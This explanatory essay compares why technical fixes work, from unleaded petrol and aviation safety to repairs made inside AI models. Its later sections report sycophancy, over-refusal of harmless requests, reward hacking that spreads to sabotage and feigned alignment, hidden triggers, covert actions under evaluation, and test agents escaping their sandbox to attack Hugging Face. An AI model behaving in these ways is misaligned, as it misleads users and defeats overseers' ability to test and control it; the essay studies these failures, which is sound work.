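Midgley was also responsible for leaded petrol, having found in 1921 that a little tetraethyl lead stops knock, the uneven burning of fuel that damages engines. After poisonings and a brief suspension of sales in the mid-1920s, refiners around the world adopted it, and for the next fifty years cars spread lead dust along busy roads. Lead damages children's brains at levels that cause no visible illness.

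American refiners began removing lead from petrol to protect a different repair, the catalytic converter. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in exhaust by about 90 percent. They did it with converters that pass the exhaust through a honeycomb coated with platinum and similar metals, where the gases react to form mostly carbon dioxide and water. Lead coats the metal, and a few tankfuls of leaded petrol can ruin a converter. So the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made larger filling stations sell unleaded petrol from July 1974, through a narrow nozzle, and new cars had a filler neck too small for the leaded nozzle. Leaded petrol was cheaper, and some drivers widened the filler neck or used a funnel. EPA surveys in the early 1980s found that over a tenth of the cars that needed unleaded petrol were getting leaded.

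Converters alone would have ended leaded petrol slowly, as old cars wore out. The EPA sped this up on health grounds, and in 1985 it ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90 percent within a year. A complete ban for road vehicles followed in 1996.

By then the agency had unusually good evidence from a national health survey, which was taking blood samples from thousands of Americans in the same years that the converters arrived. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that average blood lead had dropped 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, closely following the fall in lead sold in petrol. They found that changes in the laboratory or in who took part couldn't explain the drop. Among children aged one to five, the average fell from about 15 micrograms in the late 1970s to 0.8 in 2011 to 2016. Taking lead out of petrol doesn't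 account for all of that, since manufacturers also stopped using lead in house paint and in the solder of food cans. But those changes don't match the timing of the early drop nearly as well.

Algeria was the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, and it stopped in 2021. Small propeller planes still burn leaded fuel in many places.

Refiners still had to stop engines from knocking, and one additive they used was methyl tertiary-butyl ether (MTBE), which American companies began adding to petrol in 1979. Its use grew much faster after 1990, when Congress required petrol in smoggy cities to contain more oxygen, and MTBE could make up over a tenth of the fuel. It dissolves easily in water and barely sticks to soil, so when an underground tank leaked, the MTBE reached wells before the rest of the petrol. It tastes rather like turpentine, and people can detect it at a few dozen parts per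 billion. In 1996 Santa Monica in California closed wells that supplied about half its drinking water. California banned MTBE from 2004, and most American refiners switched to ethanol in 2006.

MTBE cost water companies and oil companies a great deal of money, but there is little evidence that it made anybody ill. It causes tumours in rats and mice at high doses, but nobody has shown that it caused cancer in people who drank it, and most people would have refused water with far lower concentrations. Much of the demand for MTBE came from the rule on oxygen, so only part of the damage counts against the removal of lead. That part is small compared with the 95 percent fall in children's blood lead. The damage was also avoidable, because chemists could have tested how MTBE moves through wet soil before refiners put it into tens of thousands of leaky tanks.

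### Flying, decade by decade

Cooling and petrol each had one ingredient to replace. Airliners can crash for thousands of reasons, yet flying has become safer more steadily than either of them did. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measures the risk as the chance that a passenger boarding a flight somewhere in the world will die on it, and MIT News reports his most recent results.

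| Years | One passenger death per |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk of death per boarding has roughly halved every decade and is now about 39 times lower than at the start. Yearly boardings grew about eightfold between the first period and the last, which offset some of the gain, but the expected number of deaths a year still fell by around four-fifths.

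According to MIT News, Barnett says that his figures don't explain the trend and that he would welcome research on it. Engines and weather forecasts also improved over the same years, for reasons that had little to do with safety rules. The usual explanation is that the industry learns from accidents, and the best evidence for this is that particular kinds of crash stopped after someone found the cause.

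The Comet, the first jet airliner, is the classic example. Two Comets broke up in the air within three months in 1954. British investigators put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the metal split near the corner of a window. The investigators published their findings, and rival manufacturers used them too. International rules have since made investigation mandatory and defined its purpose as preventing accidents, not assigning blame.

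Reporting came later, after a crash that a report might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early, because the pilots misread what a controller's clearance allowed, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. Airlines in the United States already had to report accidents and certain serious incidents to the government. In 1976 NASA started a confidential system for everything less serious, which gives pilots who report honest mistakes some protection from punishment. The system has collected around two million reports.

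The Washington crash also led the FAA to require a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The effect of such a redesign is clearer for wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that can push a plane down as it lands. According to NASA, wind shear caused or helped to cause 26 large airliner accidents in the United States from 1964 to 1985, which killed 620 people. The FAA then required pilot training and cockpit detectors, and airports installed better radar. Since then, investigators have blamed only one fatal American airline crash mainly on wind shear, which killed 37 people in 1994.

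Airlines don't all benefit equally. Barnett estimates that the riskiest countries today are about as safe as the safest were forty or fifty years ago. Risk can also vary within a country. *Airline Safety*, a study of the decade to 1986, found that American jet airlines founded after deregulation had twelve times the death risk per flight of the established ones. Most of these new airlines had never had a fatal crash, so the figure depends on very few accidents, but it is a reason not to assume that newcomers pick up the older companies' habits on their own.

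### Five conditions

Five factors might explain why these repairs worked and others failed: whether outsiders could measure the harm, how fast the results came in, whether people could undo a mistake, whether a good substitute existed, and whether a rule bound every competitor. The table compares the three successes with five repairs that did worse.

| Repair | Result | Independent measurement | Fast feedback | Reversible | Good substitute | Rule for all |
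|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing CFCs | Worked | Yes | No | Slowly | Yes | Yes |
| Unleaded petrol | Worked | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Aviation safety | Worked | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Usually | Yes |
| Crush-resistant OxyContin | Probably backfired | Yes | No | No | Too scarce | No |
| Light cigarettes | Offset near or above 100% | No | No | No | No | No |
| BPS for BPA | Barely helped | Partly | No | Mostly | Unclear | Partly |
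| Diesel limits before road tests | Partly worked | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Levees | Partly offset | Partly | No | No | Sometimes | No |

Independent measurement seems nearly essential. Diesel cars had a working catalyst and a law that applied to every manufacturer, but the emissions limits still achieved only about half of what they should have, because the official test took place where the carmakers expected it. By contrast, anyone with the right instrument can measure CFCs in the open air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the government there cracked down, and emissions soon fell again.

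The same method has now shown that there is more HFC-23 in the air than countries' reports can explain. HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22 and one of the strongest greenhouse gases known. IGSD, an institute that campaigns for the treaty, puts HFC-23's share of the warming from all HFCs in 2019 at 15 percent. In November 2026 governments asked for more analysis and encouraged each other to share data, but they couldn't agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

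Fast feedback matters less than Popper's argument for small steps implies. The ozone layer responds over decades, and a single year is weak evidence of the trend. NOAA (2026) reports that the 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years because of unusual winds over Antarctica, though the previous year's hole had been small. Governments could instead track the ozone-destroying gases, which began to fall within a few years. Because chemists knew how chlorine destroys ozone, that fall was good evidence that the ozone layer would recover. Such a substitute measure is only as reliable as our knowledge of how it relates to the harm. OxyContin misuse also fell quickly, but it was a poor guide to deaths because users were moving to heroin.

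The harm could not be fully reversed in any of the successful cases. Lead's damage to a child's brain, for example, is permanent. Regulators can limit further harm from an aircraft type by grounding it within hours, but the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying until a second one crashed.

Substitutes and binding rules tend to come together. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, fought regulation for years and accepted an international limit in 1986, partly because it expected to sell the replacements. But it had slowed its research on them in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and built factories for HFC-134a only once there was a treaty. A company that alone gives up a cheap gas or fuel additive loses customers to those that don't, but when all of them have to give it up, the first with a good replacement makes money. With OxyContin, by contrast, one company changed one pill, and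 users could still buy a rival's.

The scores are matters of judgement, made by people who already know how each case turned out. Perrow's classification of accidents has the same weakness. Eight cases are too few to conclude more than that independent measurement and a rule that applies to everyone look the most important.

Under Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules, a technology should itself carry the cure (cause and effect), have clear criteria for success and build on a standard technical core. These rules do about as well on the same cases. New refrigerants and unleaded petrol pass all three. Aviation passes on criteria and core but only partly passes on cause and effect, because so much depends on pilots and controllers. Light cigarettes fail on cause and effect because the holes didn't reduce the smoke a determined smoker could draw, and OxyContin also fails on it if the aim was fewer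 deaths and not just less snorting. The rules sort these cases correctly. But diesel catalysts and levees also pass all three, because the rules don't account for manufacturers switching the catalysts off or towns growing behind the levees. CFCs would have passed in 1930 too.

### How often fixes fail

Collections of failed repairs can't show how often repairs fail, though anyone who reads about repairs is likely to conclude that most do. In *Why Things Bite Back* (1996), the historian Edward Tenner describes many "revenge effects", from football helmets that encouraged players to hit with their heads to imported plants that overran the land they were meant to protect. The book is careful and Tenner isn't hostile to technology, but he chose the cases because they had gone wrong. Without knowing how many fixes were tried, readers can't work out a failure rate from them. A hundred failures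 would be 10 percent of a thousand fixes, but 0.1 percent of a hundred thousand.

Successful fixes get overlooked for a related reason. They leave nothing to investigate, and hardly anybody now thinks of closed streetcar doors as a technology. Famous successes are also a poor sample, since people write about cases like the Montreal Protocol because they went unusually well.

To estimate how often fixes work, a researcher has to collect the fixes before looking at their results. Some researchers have done this within a single field. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers, 2009) covers 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras, with 574 separate checks for crime that had moved elsewhere. Some crime had moved in 26 percent of the checks, while in 27 percent crime also fell in places or at times that the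 measure didn't cover. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to work out the total effect, and where crime had moved to nearby areas, the amount was usually smaller than the reduction. Etzioni's guess about street lights, which he made without data, was therefore mostly right.

In *Bicycle Helmets and Risky Behaviour* (2019), Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of risk compensation, the idea that cyclists take more risks when they wear helmets. Eighteen studies did not support the idea, three had mixed results, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory.

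Robert Hahn, Randall Lutter and Kip Viscusi examined 24 American health and safety regulations from the 1990s in *Do Federal Regulations Reduce Mortality?* (2000). They assumed that every $15 million a rule costs leads to one extra death, because poorer people spend less on their health. On that assumption, more than half of the rules caused more deaths than they prevented, although the 24 together saved lives because a few prevented so many deaths. The result depends heavily on the $15 million figure. Many of the rules also had aims other than preventing deaths, so a rule could fail this test and still be worthwhile.

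These samples have biases too. Researchers are more likely to evaluate a fix that somebody cared about, and journals may be more likely to publish striking results. A failure rate for locks and street lights also doesn't apply to refrigerants or painkillers. Averages obscure how much the cases differ in size. If 99 fixes each save ten lives a year and one causes 38,000 deaths (the highest estimate for OxyContin), the failure rate is only 1 percent, but the hundred together have done enormous harm.

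## Repairs made inside AI models

AI companies build a language model in two stages and make most of their repairs in the second. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including insults and falsehoods, and often fails to do what a user asks. In the second stage, post-training, the company changes the model's behaviour without retraining it from scratch. Much of post-training makes the model more useful, but the part that aims to remove harmful behaviour is a partial fix, because people go on using the model.

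OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training steps. The company first trains the model on good answers written by people or by existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it gives the model a prompt, scores its answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Many of the scores come indirectly from people. Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. They can't read millions of answers, so the company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer they would pick, and uses its predictions as scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a common variant, another AI model compares the answers, guided by a written list of principles.

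### How ratings produce sycophancy

A company wants true and useful answers, but training rewards answers that raters like. Raters often can't check whether an answer is true, and most people enjoy hearing that they are right. The result is sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This is a fairly pure case of Goodhart's law.

Suppose that users state a false belief and that, before this training, the model agrees with them 20 percent of the time (the figures are invented). When raters compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they pick the agreeing one 60 percent of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard mathematical treatment, training then changes the model's odds of agreeing like this:

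new odds = old odds × 1.5ⁿ

Here n is how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores, relative to how strongly it holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If raters instead prefer the correction 60 percent of the time, training divides the odds by 1.5ⁿ.

| Training pressure n | Model agrees, if raters lean towards agreement | Model agrees, if raters lean towards correction |
|---|---|---|
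| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

RLHF turns raters' mild bias toward agreement into strong sycophancy in the model, but it nearly eliminates sycophancy if the raters lean slightly the other way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that sycophancy rises when agreeing answers are more common among the high-scoring answers than among all the model's answers. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also cautions that RLHF can make models more or less sycophantic, depending on the comparison data.

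*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also proposes a correction. Among models that are no more sycophantic than the original, the company would choose the one closest to what ordinary training produces. In the example, this would hold agreement at 20 percent. The correction would stop training from adding sycophancy but wouldn't remove what was already there.

Researchers noticed the problem before most people had used a chatbot. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the work to a 2022 finding by Ethan Perez and colleagues that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied five AI assistants and comparisons that Anthropic had collected from raters. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that the raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs,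 and that training on such preferences sometimes led models to agree with users rather than tell the truth.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed sycophancy through successive stages of training and, as its title suggests, disputes that preferences cause it. It tested separately for abandoning a correct answer under pressure, echoing a user's opinions and protecting a user's self-image. If much of the sycophancy arises before the preference stage, better raters would not be enough to fix it.

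### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

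OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. People at the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests required for a launch measured it. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' approval. The user trial was unlikely to catch the fault, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and sycophantic answers tend to please people.

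By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Popper's small, reversible step worked here almost as he described. OpenAI still had the old model and ran it on computers it controlled, so it could undo the mistake far faster than a carmaker could recall an airbag. It was also lucky that the fault was so obvious, because a model that was only slightly flattering might have drawn no complaints and stayed in use for years.

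OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and says it will hold back a model because of its behaviour even when users like it. But the problem is wider than one update. *SycEval* (Aaron Fanous and colleagues, 2025) found that three leading models changed their answers to mathematical and medical questions in 58 percent of cases when challenged. The changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one in about 15 percent of cases and a wrong answer with a right one in about 44 percent. A repair that only stopped the models from changing their answers would therefore have left them wrong more often.

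In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to reconcile. They also rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the model more. A company that repairs sycophancy may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't, as a refiner would have if it alone had removed lead from petrol.

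Some of the harm may also be hard to separate from qualities people reasonably value. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which had 877 participants rate conversations between chatbots and users, found that sycophancy consistently went together with empathy. Participants liked one part of sycophancy, the chatbot's excitement, but disliked another, its obsequiousness. Engineers can presumably remove the obsequiousness without losing the warmth, but removing all the uncritical agreement may make a chatbot feel colder.

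### Refusing harmless requests

Companies also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this repair can make them refuse harmless ones too. If raters reward a model for refusing questions about killing people, it may learn to refuse other questions that contain the word "kill". Paul Röttger and colleagues built *XSTest* (2023), a test with 250 such harmless questions, including how to kill, or stop, a computer program. Meta's Llama 2, released that year, refused 38 percent of them outright. Justin Cui and colleagues compared 32 models in *OR-Bench* (2024) and found that those that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too.

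Most requests are harmless, so even a low rate of mistaken refusals adds up. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a model refuses 95 percent of the dangerous ones and 2 percent of the rest. It would refuse about 21 harmless requests for each dangerous one it refused. That ratio would be absurd if the danger were mild rudeness, but easily justified if it were help with a biological weapon.

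The tradeoff has eased as training has improved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, which the company began releasing in September 2026, handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. This is the company's own assessment, but it's plausible because much of the early over-refusal came from crude cues such as single words. The remaining cases are harder because a nurse and a poisoner may ask the same question about a drug, and if the model can't tell them apart, any answer that helps the nurse will also help the poisoner.

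### When cheating spreads

A company can score a model's work on programming tasks without relying on anyone's taste. The model writes a program, other software tests it, and the model earns reward if the program passes. But there is often an easier way to pass, such as writing a program that recognises the test and returns the expected result. Earning reward without doing the task is called reward hacking.

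In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also started to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When it was given code for detecting reward hacking to work on, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time.

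The researchers then applied the usual repair, RLHF on chat-style prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-style tests but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out a job over many steps. Anyone who had tested it only in chat would have thought the repair had worked.

Three remedies did better. The first was to prevent the cheating, and the second was to use more varied safety training that went beyond chat. The third was inoculation prompting, in which the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still cheated, but the wider misconduct mostly didn't follow. A likely explanation is that, in the text models learn from, people who cheat also tend to be dishonest in other ways, so rewarding cheating strengthens those other traits too. If the instructions permit reward hacking, doing it no longer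 implies a dishonest character.

Later attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3, a later Meta model, on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so honest solutions would fail. Models that learned to cheat became broadly misaligned, with overall scores of 0.25 to 0.36 on a scale where higher is worse. Models trained with inoculation prompting also cheated, but they scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the method in the models they tested.

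Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance, which would be useful if someone else were going to train the model later. They had the model study about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards it defended this view in every test of its stated beliefs, including direct questions, debates and hostile prompting, so the repair seemed to have worked. But when the model learned to cheat, its misalignment scores rose to between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than those of any cheating model that had not studied the documents.

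### Clean tests and hidden triggers

Ordinary safety training can also leave faults that appear only in particular circumstances. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, one in five of which was for a fish dish containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When the researchers reworded the same questions to mention fishing or the sea, the model gave misaligned answers to some of them up to 8.7 percent of the time.

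The researchers also trained models on insecure computer code, which makes them misbehave quite broadly, and then tried the usual remedy of further training on good examples, in this case 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked for a format that resembled code. The repair clearly removed most of the harm, but a developer who relied on the standard questions would have thought it had removed nearly all of it.

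Inoculation prompting also left triggers for misconduct. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on its own answers, which is closer to what companies do. This reduced the effect, but the model still gave misaligned answers about 12 percent of the time when the inoculation prompt appeared again. In other experiments, prompts similar to the original, or with the opposite meaning, also triggered misconduct. These tests were small and artificial and used simpler training than reinforcement learning, so the rates may not carry over to commercial models.

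The bad behaviour in these experiments depends on cues that the test happens to lack, so the test can miss it even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Similarly, some diesel cars polluted more at temperatures just below those in the laboratory. As with the cars, testers need to vary the conditions, and especially to include ones that resemble whatever went wrong in training.

### Training against covert behaviour

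A model is harder to assess if it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a joint study of training models to avoid "covert actions", which means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. For example, a model might claim to have finished work that it hasn't done.

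OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how researchers gave the company's o3 and o4-mini models written rules against deception and trained them to reason about the rules before acting. The researchers trained the models on a narrow range of situations, then tested them on 26 evaluations that other researchers had built independently, with more than 180 environments in all. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) also reports how often the models' written reasoning mentioned that they were being tested.

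| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning mentions a test, o3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Reasoning mentions a test, o4-mini | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| Deception in realistic ChatGPT conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer after training, but the training could have either removed the behaviour or taught the model to conceal it, and the two look the same from outside. Evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, also rose, which makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers edited o3's reasoning to test whether this awareness affected its behaviour. Covert actions increased when they removed remarks about being tested and decreased when they added such remarks.

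The figures put a rough upper limit on how much of the improvement awareness of being tested can explain. If every response that mentioned a test after training would otherwise have contained a covert action, the rate of covert actions would be 4.9 percent for o3 and 5.8 percent for o4-mini. Awareness would then account for a little over a third of o3's improvement and about two-thirds of o4-mini's. This limit covers only awareness that the models put into words. A model might also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, and these figures don't measure how often that happens.

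The conversations in the last row of the table are closer to ordinary use, and there the training cut deception by only a little over half. OpenAI measured this reduction differently, so the two aren't directly comparable, and OpenAI doesn't fully understand the gap between them. Still, halving deception in real use would be a substantial repair.

To make the problem harder, the researchers also trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor. Later training against covert actions largely suppressed the goal, though further probing still found cases where the model acted on it. When they trained a repaired o4-mini on other skills, such as coding, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3 to 0.8 percent. Little of the repair was lost, but a company that adds new skills after the repair needs to test again.

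Evaluation awareness may become a larger problem even if repair methods stay the same. In a separate training run that OpenAI did only to make a model more capable, the share of responses that mentioned a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. Apollo Research concluded that the method as studied wouldn't be enough for future models.

Much of the study depended on reading the models' reasoning. In 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. It also found that Astra behaved better, with roughly half as many flags for serious misconduct in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both findings can be true, but the drop in flags is less reassuring to the extent that the flags depended on what the reasoning revealed.

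### Ten failures, repaired automatically

The broadest evidence that repairs inside models work comes from a study in which AI systems made the repairs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten faults that researchers already knew how to measure, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and inventing facts. For each fault, five AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The agent could then see and build on what the others had tried.

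The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model. The researchers ran each method on three to five tests and scored it on each by the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root, so a method had to improve the model on every test to score above zero. A method that closed 60 percent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 40 percent.

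For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test that no agent had tried to optimise for. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, and to nearly all of the simulated conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the fault. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. When the agents optimised for a single test, the results did not generalise, so using several tests seems to have protected the study from Goodhart's law.

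The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores will be partly luck.

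A repair can also help while leaving much of the harm in place. In sycophancy experiments that tested which parts of the set-up mattered, the complete system closed only about 23 to 29 percent of the gap to a perfect score.

A smaller experiment more closely resembled commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It had to address all ten faults together because repairing one can make another worse. Trained on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full training.

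The monitoring system confirmed cheating by the automated researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to score higher by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts. But the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so we can't infer much from this rate about what a more determined agent could do.

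The study met several of the conditions that helped to replace CFCs and lead. An independent program measured each fault, feedback came within the hour, and failed attempts could be discarded with almost no loss. These conditions may not hold for the faults that worry people most. Chen and colleagues note that some dangerous behaviour may appear only over days of work, that nobody can optimise against a fault without a test for it, and that they didn't check whether the repairs survive extensive later training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on research questions whose answers people can't easily judge, automated researchers could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen without any agent intending harm, and it would leave a company confident in a repair that had failed.

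### Whether safeguards fail together

Since no single repair is reliable, companies combine several so that harm occurs only if all of them fail, an approach called defence in depth. Suppose a company has three safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they always fail in the same situations, they fail together 10 percent of the time, and the second and third add no protection.

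The real rate will usually lie in between, because safeguards can share a weakness, as the cooling pumps shared a power supply. Suppose that 5 percent of situations defeat all three safeguards at once, and that their other failures are independent. Each safeguard still fails 10 percent of the time, but all three now fail together about 5 percent of the time, fifty times as often as if all their failures were independent. A less reliable safeguard can be the better choice if it fails for sufficiently different reasons. If the company replaces one of the three with a safeguard that fails 20 percent of the time, but for unrelated reasons, the joint failure rate drops to about 1 percent.

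Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, judged whether seven techniques that researchers use or propose would be vulnerable to each of seven conditions. Three resemble current practice: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), its variant with AI raters, and weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, and a stronger system learns from the combined result.

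The table gives their verdicts, with "yes" where the condition could defeat the technique. "Cost" means developers may be unwilling to pay for the technique. "Misconduct spreads" refers to the kind of generalisation seen in the reward-hacking study, and "poor carry-over" means good behaviour learned in training may not extend to new situations.

| Technique | Cost | Sudden leap in ability | Early deception | AI systems collude | Misconduct spreads | Answers hard to judge | Poor carry-over |
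|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI raters | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

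The three techniques closest to current practice are affordable but share nearly all their weaknesses, so combining them may add much less protection than it appears to. The two with the fewest weaknesses are expensive, so a company racing its competitors is unlikely to choose them. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because each addresses most of the other's weaknesses. Both would still depend on good behaviour carrying over to new situations, and nobody has shown that debate works in a leading commercial model.

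Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of the verdicts are debatable. For instance, they say in their summary that iterated amplification doesn't have problems with deception and collusion, but in their discussion they say it may be prone to both. More importantly, readers can't tell from a shared "yes" how often two techniques would fail together, because both can be vulnerable to the same kind of problem but fail in different cases.

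There is some direct evidence that safety measures can fail together. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained models to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Hubinger's team then tried to remove the behaviour with RLHF, with training on examples of good behaviour, and with training against prompts designed to provoke misconduct, but it could survive all three. The GPT-4o update is a milder example from a real product. The user trial should have caught the effects of the thumbs-up signal, but both depended on what users liked.

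A company could measure how often its safeguards miss the same cases, for failures it already knows how to provoke. It would test each safeguard separately on the same difficult cases, record which ones get through, and compare the number that get past every safeguard with the number expected if the safeguards failed independently. If each of three safeguards misses 100 cases out of 1,000, about one case would be expected to get past all three. If 40 do, the company has much less protection than it thought, and it can study those 40 cases before deciding what to add.

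## Tests, human oversight and safety policies around AI systems

To find out how much damage an AI model could do, a company has to let it try, and in 2026 some of these tests damaged real organisations. The usual test of hacking ability is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Testers often switch off the finished product's safeguards, because they would block the attack and hide what the model can do. The barriers around the test are then the main protection for outsiders.

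### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and some private data. They also got into an application on Modal, a cloud platform, and into OpenAI's own research systems.

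OpenAI asked two outside groups to study what the agents had done: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at the company. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in a summary of the report that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 joined the attack.

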